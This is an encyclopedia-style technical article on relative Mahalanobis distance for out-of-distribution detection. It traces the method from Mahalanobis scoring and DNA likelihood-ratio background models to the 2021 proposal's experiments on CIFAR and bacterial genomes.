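# Relative Mahalanobis distance: subtracting a background Gaussian to detect near-distribution novelty

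## Unfamiliar inputs and the Mahalanobis score

Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is a score for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising that an input comes from a source or class absent from a neural network's training data. Inputs from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution. RMD modifies an older score, the Mahalanobis distance, which works well on inputs that are very different from the training data but often fails on OOD inputs that resemble it.

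Detecting unfamiliar inputs matters because an ordinary classifier always returns one of its known labels. A network built to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as a cat or a dog, possibly with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average predicted probability of 91%. They worried that a medical model, for example, might issue confident diagnoses when it should refer difficult cases to a person.

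An OOD detector computes a score for each input, higher for less familiar inputs, and compares it with a threshold. The classifier's label stands unless the score exceeds the threshold, in which case the detector flags the input and the surrounding system decides what to do. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) lists calling in a human, moving to a safe state and declining to predict as possible responses. The detector can err by flagging a familiar input or by missing a foreign one. Raising the threshold makes false flags rarer but lets more foreign inputs through.

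### Near and far novelty

Researchers often test detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 object classes. The two share no classes. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD because they show new classes but are still small photographs of single objects. Pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset are far-OOD for the same model because they differ in both content and style.

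Benchmarks define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a near-OOD set differs from the training data only in meaning, while a far-OOD set also shows an obvious covariate shift, a change in how the images look. Covariate shift alone does not make an input OOD, so a blurry photo of a dog still belongs to the dog class. In the successor benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept a division by content for CIFAR. They found similarity of meaning too ambiguous for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. A gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet is therefore partly built into the benchmark, unlike a gap on CIFAR, which is an empirical finding.

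### Features

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each computing a new list of numbers from the previous one. The last layer of a classifier computes one weighted sum per class and turns the sums into probabilities with the softmax function. The list of numbers entering that layer is the input's feature vector, or its features. We write the feature vector of an input $x$ as $z = f(x)$ and its number of entries as $D$. $D$ is commonly in the hundreds or thousands; for SwinV2-B, a large image model, it is 1,024.

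Because the last layer can separate classes only with flat boundaries, training tends to gather each class's features into a separate cluster. If a new input's features lie far from every cluster, the input is probably unlike the training data. How far counts as "far" depends on the shape of the clusters, which the Mahalanobis distance takes into account. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced this distance in 1936 for work on skull measurements.

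### The score, step by step

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) used the Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar inputs to trained classifiers. The basic form of the detector needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Later work usually applies this form to the features just before the last layer.

The first step is to average the features of each class. With $K$ classes and $N_k$ training inputs in class $k$, the class mean is

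$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i .$$

The second is to measure how the features spread around their own class means, pooling all $N$ training inputs into a single covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i e_i^\top,\qquad e_i = z_i-\mu_{y_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the class of training input $i$, so $e_i$ is the input's offset from its own class mean. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature within a class, and the other entries show which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new input to class $k$ is then

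$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k),$$

and the MD score is the smallest of these distances, $\mathrm{MD}(z)=\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z)$. The minimum is there because a familiar input needs to sit close to one class only. An engineer finally picks a threshold, typically the value below which 95% of in-distribution inputs fall. Many papers put a minus sign in front of the score and call it confidence, which changes nothing but the direction of the comparison.

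All classes share one covariance matrix because there is too little data to estimate a separate one reliably for each class. This assumes that every cluster has the same shape. At $D = 1{,}024$, a covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, while ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class. If a class has fewer images than there are dimensions, its own covariance matrix has no inverse, so the distance can't be computed.

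A two-dimensional example shows what the inverse covariance does. Suppose the cat class has its mean at (0, 0) and the dog class at (12, 4), and that within each class the first feature has variance 9 and the second 0.25, with no correlation. The standard deviations are then 3 and 0.5. With no correlation, the formula reduces to dividing each squared offset by its variance and adding up. Take two new inputs, A at (3, 0) and B at (0, 2):

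| Input | Squared straight-line distance to cat | $\mathrm{MD}$ to cat | $\mathrm{MD}$ to dog | MD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 0) | 9 | 9/9 + 0 = 1 | 81/9 + 16/0.25 = 73 | 1 |
| B (0, 2) | 4 | 0 + 4/0.25 = 16 | 144/9 + 4/0.25 = 32 | 16 |

B is closer than A to the cats' mean in Euclidean distance. But cats routinely differ from that mean by 3 in the first feature and almost never by 2 in the second, so A is an ordinary cat and B is four standard deviations out. If the features are Gaussian, about 95% of cats have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 6. A threshold of 6 accepts A and flags B.

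The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between features. If two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.1 and 10. The second is larger because (1, −1) breaks the pattern that the two features tend to rise and fall together.

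### The link to Gaussian likelihood

The MD score has a second reading, as a statement about probability density. Suppose the features of class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logarithm of its density at $z$ is

$$\log p_k(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

Only the first term depends on the input, so the squared distance is minus twice the log-density, up to a constant. All classes share $\Sigma$, so the constant is the same for each, and the nearest class is the one under which the features have the highest density. In the example, the densities of A and B under the cat Gaussian differ by a factor of $e^{7.5}$, about 1,800.

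Lee and colleagues based their argument for Gaussian features on the form of the classifier. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given $z$ has exactly the softmax form that the last layer computes. The converse does not hold, since a softmax layer can classify accurately on features that are far from Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claimed only that trained features might fit the model. Expanding the squared distance also produces a term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which is equal for all classes and cancels in the class probabilities. The MD score keeps this term, so it can respond to variation that has no bearing on which class an input belongs to.

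### Measuring a detector

Papers in this area often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

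In a small example, twenty in-distribution inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four OOD inputs have scores 6.5, 18.5, 25 and 40. The OOD input has the higher score in 6 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 64 of the 80 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input, so the AUROC is 80%. To accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, or 19 of the 20, the threshold must be just above 19. That threshold also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%.

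Papers define FPR95 in different ways. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count in-distribution inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95, read literally, is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake when 95% of OOD inputs are caught. In the toy example, that would mean a threshold below 6.5 and a rate of 70% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

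A high AUROC can coexist with a poor FPR95. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the basic MD score of Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for the simplest baseline, the classifier's highest softmax probability. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the score detected only 54.5% of the house numbers, an FPR95 of 45.5%, even though this was a far-OOD test.

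Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 1 input in 100 is OOD, and a detector catches half of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 inputs, it raises 545 flags, of which 50 are correct. Someone who has to review every flag would care more about the share of flags that are correct than about the AUROC.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best possible score divides the density of the OOD inputs by that of the in-distribution inputs. The MD score estimates only the in-distribution density, because nobody knows the OOD density in advance.

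### A sum over many dimensions

The two-dimensional example hides the main difficulty. One can always rotate the feature space so that its axes are uncorrelated within classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, the paper that introduced RMD, use this to write the squared distance as a plain sum,

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d},$$

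where $l_d$ is the input's offset from the class mean along axis $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance along it. Each axis gets the same say, whether or not it has anything to do with the novelty in question.

Because the Mahalanobis score sums over all axes, it can miss inputs that are very unusual along only one. Suppose there is a single class with exactly Gaussian features and $D = 1{,}024$. For in-distribution inputs, each term of the sum averages 1, so the total averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. If a new kind of input is shifted by three standard deviations along one axis, a detector that used only that axis would have an AUROC of about 97%. The shift adds only 9 on average to the full sum, so the full score has an AUROC of about 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If the new inputs are instead shifted by half a standard deviation along every axis, the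 total rises by 256 on average and the AUROC exceeds 99.9%.

This fits the usual results if far-OOD inputs disturb many directions and near-OOD inputs only a few. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still describes detection without retraining as mature for far-OOD inputs and weak for near-OOD ones. For the image model ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Shin and Kim measured an AUROC of 92.7% for the MD score on the far-OOD sets and 79.0% on the near-OOD sets, though part of that gap comes from how the benchmark sorts its sets.

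Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In four ImageNet models, they found the main directions of variation in the combined features of familiar and foreign inputs. They then computed the Mahalanobis score on only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the shortfall that any feature-based score could have made up.

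Choosing different directions cannot fix all of the shortfall. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped.

Their gain of 10 points also depended on having examples of the foreign inputs, which a working detector lacks. The selection did not carry over from one kind of novelty to another. For a smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with one set of new object classes made the score worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. A detector in use must set the weight of each direction before it receives novel inputs, and the original RMD score does so from the training data alone.

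## Bacterial DNA and the idea of a background model, 2019–2020

The subtraction in RMD comes from an attempt to recognise the DNA of unknown bacteria. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an input is given its training data. The estimates depended heavily on general properties of DNA, so they trained a second model to capture those properties and subtracted its log-probability from the first model's.

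### High likelihood for the wrong images

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed modeling the density of the training data and distrusting any input whose density is low, which requires no class labels. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10 and found that all three gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. One of the models, Glow, used 3.46 bits for unseen CIFAR-10 images and only 2.39 for house numbers. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reported the same failure in a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator.

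### A benchmark built on discovery dates

Identifying bacteria from DNA helps doctors diagnose infections such as sepsis. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier for this job will often receive DNA from bacteria it was not trained on. To simulate this, they downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes, treated each genus as a class and sorted the genera by date of discovery.

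The ten in-distribution genera, among them *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*, were known before 2011. The OOD classes are sixty genera discovered from 2011 to 2015, used for tuning, and sixty discovered from 2016 onwards, used for the final test. The in-distribution test sequences also come from genomes released since 2016, so a detector cannot succeed by memorising training genomes.

Each input is a DNA fragment of 250 letters (A, C, G or T), a typical length for a sequencing machine's output. The version in the catalogue of Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow has 1,000,000 training sequences, 100,000 test sequences from genera seen in training and 600,000 from the unseen test genera. The new genera sit among the known ones on the bacterial family tree, which makes this a near-OOD task.

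Ren and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict each letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it. The network was right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its 250 letters, and as an OOD score it reached an AUROC of only 62.6%.

The main confounder was GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and related bacteria tend to have similar values. An unfamiliar sequence could get a high likelihood from its GC-content alone, even if it had none of the patterns typical of the known genera.

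A toy calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model has learned one pattern of ten letters, half of them G or C, and predicts each of those letters with probability 0.9. Everywhere else, it gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each. A background model uses only the letter frequencies. The table compares a foreign sequence rich in G and C with a familiar one that contains the pattern.

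| Sequence | GC-content | Log-likelihood, full model | Log-likelihood, background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, no pattern | 70% | −331.4 | −331.4 | 0 |
| Familiar, with pattern | 50% | −338.7 | −351.7 | 13.0 |

The full model assigns a higher likelihood to the foreign sequence than to the familiar one, because the foreign sequence gains 20 in log-likelihood from its letter frequencies, while the familiar sequence gains only 13 from the pattern. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood leaves only the pattern's contribution.

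### Why the background cancels

Ren and colleagues assume that an input $x$ has a background part $x_B$, governed by general statistics, and a semantic part $x_S$, with patterns specific to the training classes. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is the product $p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. With $p_\theta$ for the full model and $p_{\theta_0}$ for the background model, the log of the likelihood ratio is

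$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \big[\log p_\theta(x_B)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\big] + \big[\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)\big].$$

If both models fit the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero. The second bracket is large for familiar inputs, because only the full model has learned their patterns. It should be small for foreign inputs, whose patterns neither model has learned. A low ratio therefore marks an input as OOD.

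Both models score the whole sequence, so nobody has to identify which letters are background. A model that predicts letter by letter also doesn't need strict independence, because its log-likelihood is a sum with one term per letter, and the background terms cancel as long as their totals agree under the two models.

The background model has the same architecture as the full one, but its training sequences contain random mutations. At each position, with probability $\mu$, the procedure replaces the letter with a random draw from the four. This destroys most specific patterns but mostly keeps the general composition. At $\mu = 0.2$, a ten-letter pattern survives intact only about 20% of the time, while a GC-content of 70% falls only to 66%. Ren and colleagues also tried a penalty on large network weights, which discourages memorisation.

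Performance depends on the amount of noise. With $\mu = 0.01$ and no penalty, the background model was so similar to the full model that the AUROC on the tuning genera was 55.1%. The best combination, $\mu = 0.1$ with a small penalty, gave 77.5%. Ren and colleagues chose these settings using examples of OOD bacteria, though not from the genera in the final test. They also tuned on artificially mutated sequences of known bacteria and got the same settings.

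### Results on DNA and images

The table gives mean AUROCs over ten training runs, with the MD score for comparison. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains pictures of handwritten digits.

| Training data | OOD data | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | MD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bacterial genera | 60 newer genera | 62.6% | 75.5% | 52.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 8.9% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
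| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.5% | 93.0% | 72.8% |

The digit had the higher raw likelihood in about 91% of pairs of one digit and one item of clothing. The background in these images was mostly the black area around the object. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood, and digits have more black around them than clothes do.

The gain on DNA was smaller, but the ratio still beat every alternative that Ren and colleagues tried. The best alternative, adapted from the ODIN score of Liang and colleagues, reached 69.7%. The MD score did little better than guessing. Ren and colleagues suggested this was because the new genera are closely interlaced with the known ones. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the MD score varied widely between runs, and its mean was far below what Lee and colleagues had measured with a different ResNet.

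New genera were generally easier to detect when they were genetically further from the known ones. For the likelihood ratio, the correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.57. On *Lelliottia*, one of the closest relatives of the known genera, the ratio's AUROC was only 53.5%, while averaging the predictions of 20 classifiers gave 86.6%. On *Dietzia*, the ratio reached 79.6% and the averaged classifiers 30.6%. Removing the background helped more with some kinds of near-OOD input than with others, and the classifiers evidently used information that the ratio did not capture.

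At a true-positive rate of 80%, the likelihood ratio had a false-positive rate of 47.4%, down from 66.1% for the raw likelihood. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019) acknowledged that the method was not yet accurate enough for real applications. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reported an AUROC of only 77% on the same benchmark with pre-trained transformers.

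### Other choices of background

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) used an ordinary image compressor as the background model, which requires no second network and no tuning of noise. A compressor that stores an image in $L$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so subtracting $L$ from the generative model's negative log-likelihood in bits also gives a log-likelihood ratio. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the subtraction raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%.

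In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained the background model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of photographs. They had found that Glow models trained on quite different image sets ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. Most of the likelihood came from local regularities, such as smooth patches, that all natural images share.

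Their experiments also show that subtraction helps much less when the two models do not fit the background equally well. With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD data, subtracting one Glow model from another raised the AUROC from 8.8% to 93.9%. Subtracting a PixelCNN++ model from the same Glow model raised it only to 16.6%. Both background models learned from the same broad collection, so the difference came from their architectures.

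All these results are for far-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the matched Glow models of Schirrmeister and colleagues improved only from 51.7% to 66.8%. The scores of Serrà and colleagues rose from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow, but only from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++. Subtracting a background corrected the unexpectedly high likelihoods of house-number images much more reliably than it separated similar photographs.

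### Splitting the Mahalanobis distance

The MD score worked well on far-OOD images, but it was unclear why. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted its assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. A softmax classifier compares features largely by their angle, so the features of each class tend to spread outwards in their own direction. They suspected that the score worked well because of directions that hardly matter for classification.

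To test this, they split the squared distance along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the uncorrelated axes of the sum $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$. Their partial Mahalanobis distance keeps only a chosen set $S$ of these axes:

$$\mathrm{MD}_S(z)=\sum_{d\in S}\frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}.$$

Their marginal Mahalanobis distance keeps all axes but ignores the class labels. It fits a single Gaussian to all the training features, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and measures

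$$\mathrm{MD}_0(z)=(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

For a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, Kamoi and Kobayashi measured these AUROCs:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MD score, all 512 axes | 93.92% |
| Partial distance, the 9 axes with the most variance | 88.09% |
| Partial distance, the other 503 axes | 94.05% |
| Marginal distance, all 512 axes | 93.92% |
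| Marginal distance, without its 9 axes of most variance | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.33% |

The nine leading axes held about 70% of the variance, yet dropping them did not worsen detection. Images of house numbers varied more than CIFAR-10 images even along the axes where the training data varied little, and such deviations barely change the Euclidean distance.

The low-variance axes that contributed most to detecting house numbers were of little use for telling the ten classes apart. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a simple classifier on the first nine axes of the marginal distance, which are computed without labels, and it reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. A classifier trained on the remaining 503 reached only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%.

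They then compared the MD score and the marginal distance on 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data. They used the extended detector of Lee and colleagues, which combines several layers of the network and learns their weights from OOD examples. When the OOD examples came from the same dataset as the test, the two distances never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points of AUROC.

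The MD score and the marginal distance differed more when the detector's layer weights had been fitted on a different kind of OOD input from the one used for testing. When a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with weights fitted on house numbers, was tested on scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, the MD score fell to 43.4% and the marginal distance to 76.7%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the MD score was higher, at 98.4% against 93.0% for the marginal distance. Using labels therefore mattered in some settings but did not consistently improve the results.

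If the Mahalanobis distance relies on information that the classifier ignores, it should combine well with a score based on the classifier's output. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the marginal distance with ODIN, one such score. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on the varied photographs of TinyImageNet, again with weights fitted on house numbers, ODIN alone reached 68.2%, the marginal distance alone 74.1%, and the two together 86.3%.

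The pattern did not hold for every network. With a network trained to compare images by their distance from class averages, the Euclidean distance scored 84.7% on a test with handwritten characters, while the marginal Mahalanobis distance scored 80.3%. Kamoi and Kobayashi advised caution with new architectures and datasets. They did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the standard near-OOD pair.

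This raised a problem for extending the likelihood ratio to the Mahalanobis distance. A good background model should score familiar and foreign inputs about equally, so that the subtraction removes only what they share. But the label-free Gaussian's distance alone detected house numbers as well as the MD score did, so subtracting it could discard useful evidence. In 2021 Ren and colleagues nevertheless chose this Gaussian as the background for RMD. They were targeting near-OOD inputs, and nobody had yet shown that the low-variance directions helped to detect those.

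## The 2021 proposal and its experiments

Ren and colleagues published RMD in June 2021 and presented it as a poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The method subtracts the input's distance to a single Gaussian, fitted to all the training features, from the MD score. This Gaussian serves as the background model, as the model trained on mutated DNA did in 2019.

### The definition

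To fit the background Gaussian, one ignores the labels, averages all $N$ training feature vectors and measures their spread around that average:

$$\mu_0=\frac1N\sum_i z_i,\qquad \Sigma_0=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i z_i z_i^\top\Big)-\mu_0\mu_0^\top .$$

The squared distance to this Gaussian, $\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$, is the marginal Mahalanobis distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi had used as a detector by itself. The relative distance to class $k$ and the RMD score are

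$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)=\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z),\qquad \mathrm{RMD}(z)=\min_k \mathrm{RMD}_k(z).$$

Since $\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$ does not depend on the class, subtracting it does not change which class is nearest to an input, and the RMD score is $\mathrm{MD}(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$. The subtraction can still change which of two inputs is scored as less familiar.

The whole procedure has six steps:

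1. Run the training inputs through the trained network and store their features and labels.
2. Compute the class means $\mu_k$ and the shared within-class covariance $\Sigma$.
3. Compute the overall mean $\mu_0$ and the total covariance $\Sigma_0$ from the same features, without the labels.
4. Invert both covariance matrices.
5. For a new input, compute the features $z$, the $K$ distances $\mathrm{MD}_k(z)$ and the background distance $\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$.
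6. Subtract $\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$ from the smallest class distance, and flag the input if the result exceeds the threshold.

Over the training set, an input's squared distances to its own class mean and to the background mean both average exactly $D$. RMD scores of familiar inputs therefore lie around zero, and many are negative. MD scores can't be negative, so a threshold chosen for one score doesn't work for the other.

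Adding a third feature to the earlier example of cats and dogs shows what the subtraction does. Suppose both classes have the same number of training images, and the new feature, brightness, has mean 0 and variance 1 in each class and is independent of the other two. Inputs A (an ordinary cat) and B are as before, with average brightness. Input C has the same first two features as A but comes from a very bright photograph.

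| Input | MD score | $\mathrm{MD}_0$ | RMD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| B (0, 2, 0) | 16 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| C (3, 0, 4) | 17 | 17.6 | −0.6 |

C is slightly stranger than B by the MD score. Its brightness adds 16 to its distance from both the cats and the background, and these cancel in RMD, so C gets the same RMD score as A. For the same reason, RMD would fail to detect a foreign input that was unusual only in its brightness.

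### A likelihood ratio on features

RMD is also a log-likelihood ratio. With $p_k$ for the Gaussian density of class $k$ and $p_0$ for that of the background,

$$\log p_k(z)-\log p_0(z) = -\tfrac12\,\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)+\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}.$$

The last term is the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs by RMD gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of their features' likelihood under the nearest class to their likelihood under the background. A low ratio marks an input as OOD, as it did for bacterial DNA.

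The 2019 method required training two generative models on raw DNA and tuning a mutation rate on OOD bacteria. RMD uses the features of an existing classifier and fits both of its densities with simple averages. It has no settings to tune and needs no OOD examples.

Relative Mahalanobis distance takes only slightly more computation than the MD score because both fits use the same stored training features. The open-source detector library pytorch-ood, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.rmd*, extends its Mahalanobis detector with an additional mean, covariance matrix and inverse covariance matrix. It adds $10^{-6}$ to the diagonal of the background covariance before inverting it, a common safeguard against a matrix that has no inverse. A new input needs $K+1$ distances instead of $K$, or 101 instead of 100 for a CIFAR-100 model.

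Like the MD score, RMD needs class labels for the training data, though many of them can be wrong. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on 396 image classifiers, most of them trained on partly wrong labels. They fitted RMD's Gaussians once on the large training set with its wrong labels and once on a much smaller validation set with correct ones. Detection was better with the training set, which they attributed to more accurate class statistics.

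### Where the plain score lost the signal

Ren and colleagues examined why the MD score fails on a near-OOD pair, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set. They used a Wide ResNet 28-10, a convolutional network with 640 features. They sorted the axes in the sum $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$ by variance and compared each axis's average contribution for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 test images.

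Along the 120 axes with the most variance, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger contributions to the score than CIFAR-100 images. The two sets looked about the same along the other 520 axes, but the score includes those axes too. If test features spread as training features do, each axis adds about 1 to a familiar image's score, so the 520 uninformative axes supply about four fifths of the total. Their random variation obscured the difference in the first 120, and the AUROC was 74.98%.

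Ren and colleagues then fitted a label-free, one-dimensional Gaussian along each axis and subtracted its distance. The contributions of the later axes shrank to nearly zero, while the first 120 still separated the two sets, and the AUROC rose to 81.08%. (Their results table has 74.91% and 81.01% for the same comparison.)

Ren et al. conjectured that the first 120 axes carry the features that distinguish classes, while the rest carry features shared by familiar and novel images. A simulation in 1,024 dimensions showed that such a mixture can make Mahalanobis distance fail to detect near-distribution novelty, but not that it caused the failure in the real network.

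Better evidence came from the partial Mahalanobis distance, which keeps only some of the axes. With the leading $d$ axes, AUROC rose to 79.72% at $d=76$ and then fell as more were added. Ren and colleagues found this optimum by trying every $d$ on the test comparison, which a working detector could not do. RMD still did slightly better, without needing to choose $d$. When they instead removed leading axes and kept the trailing ones, AUROC fell.

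Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite when they tested a CIFAR-10 model on images of house numbers: the 503 trailing axes detected them as well alone as with the leading nine. The two results are compatible if house numbers change the model's features along directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary little.

How well the marginal distance detects novelty on its own helps show whether the label-free Gaussian is a suitable background. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 52.88%, close to chance, so subtracting it could remove little evidence of novelty, and RMD gained 6 percentage points over the MD score. With the datasets reversed, the marginal distance alone reached 83.81%, so it did contain evidence of novelty, and RMD gained only 1.2 points. These results fit the theory of the likelihood ratio, but two comparisons on one pair of datasets cannot establish a rule.

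By the same reasoning, RMD should do badly on house numbers, where the marginal distance had matched the MD score at 93.92%. Ren and colleagues published no far-OOD results that could test this. In the same month, Fort and colleagues, a team that included three of RMD's inventors, tested the plain MD score on far-OOD images. With a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it reached 97.80% on house numbers and 99.03% on pictures of textures, but they reported no RMD figures for comparison.

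Humblot-Renaux and colleagues later tested both scores on seven image sets that overlapped little in meaning with the training classes. With correct training labels, the best RMD result for CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 96.1% for MD. For CIFAR-100, RMD did better, at 83.3% compared with 80.1%.

Background subtraction can also be used with densities other than Gaussians. Ren and colleagues fitted the CIFAR-100 features with normalising flows, networks that learn a density by reshaping a simple distribution through invertible steps. The class flows alone reached an AUROC of 76.10% on CIFAR-10, and subtracting a label-free flow raised it to 78.34%. Both scores from these more flexible densities beat the plain MD score, but the flow ratio scored lower than the Gaussian ratio.

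### Networks trained from scratch

The first of three sets of experiments used networks trained only on the in-distribution data. The network was the Wide ResNet for the CIFAR datasets and a small convolutional network for the bacterial benchmark, with 2,000 filters that each spanned 20 letters of DNA. Ren and colleagues measured all three scores at the end of training. "Softmax" is the classifier's highest predicted probability, the baseline proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel.

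| Training data | OOD data | Softmax | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacteria | New bacteria | 66.53% | 53.10% | 68.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.14% | 74.91% | 81.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.27% | 88.49% | 89.71% |

RMD beat the MD score in all three comparisons, with the largest gain on DNA. Its lead over the softmax baseline was much smaller, at 2.5 percentage points on DNA, 0.9 with CIFAR-100 as training data and 0.4 with CIFAR-10. MD had scored below softmax, the simplest baseline, and most of RMD's improvement closed that gap. The 2019 likelihood ratio had reached 75.5% on the same DNA benchmark.

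The MD score and the softmax baseline were the only competing detectors in the results tables. Ren and colleagues said they left out other methods because most need retraining or elaborate tuning. That reason hardly applies to the energy score, a 2020 method that combines the classifier's raw outputs and works on an ordinary trained network.

### Pre-trained networks, before and after fine-tuning

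By 2021 it was common to take a large network already trained on a broad dataset and fine-tune it by training it further on the task at hand. Ren and colleagues tested RMD before and after fine-tuning.

The image experiments used three models: ViT-B/16, a transformer; BiT R50x1, a convolutional network; and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The text experiments used BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. The text benchmark, CLINC, consists of short requests to a digital assistant, sorted by intent, meaning what the user wants. Its OOD inputs are requests that fit none of the known intents.

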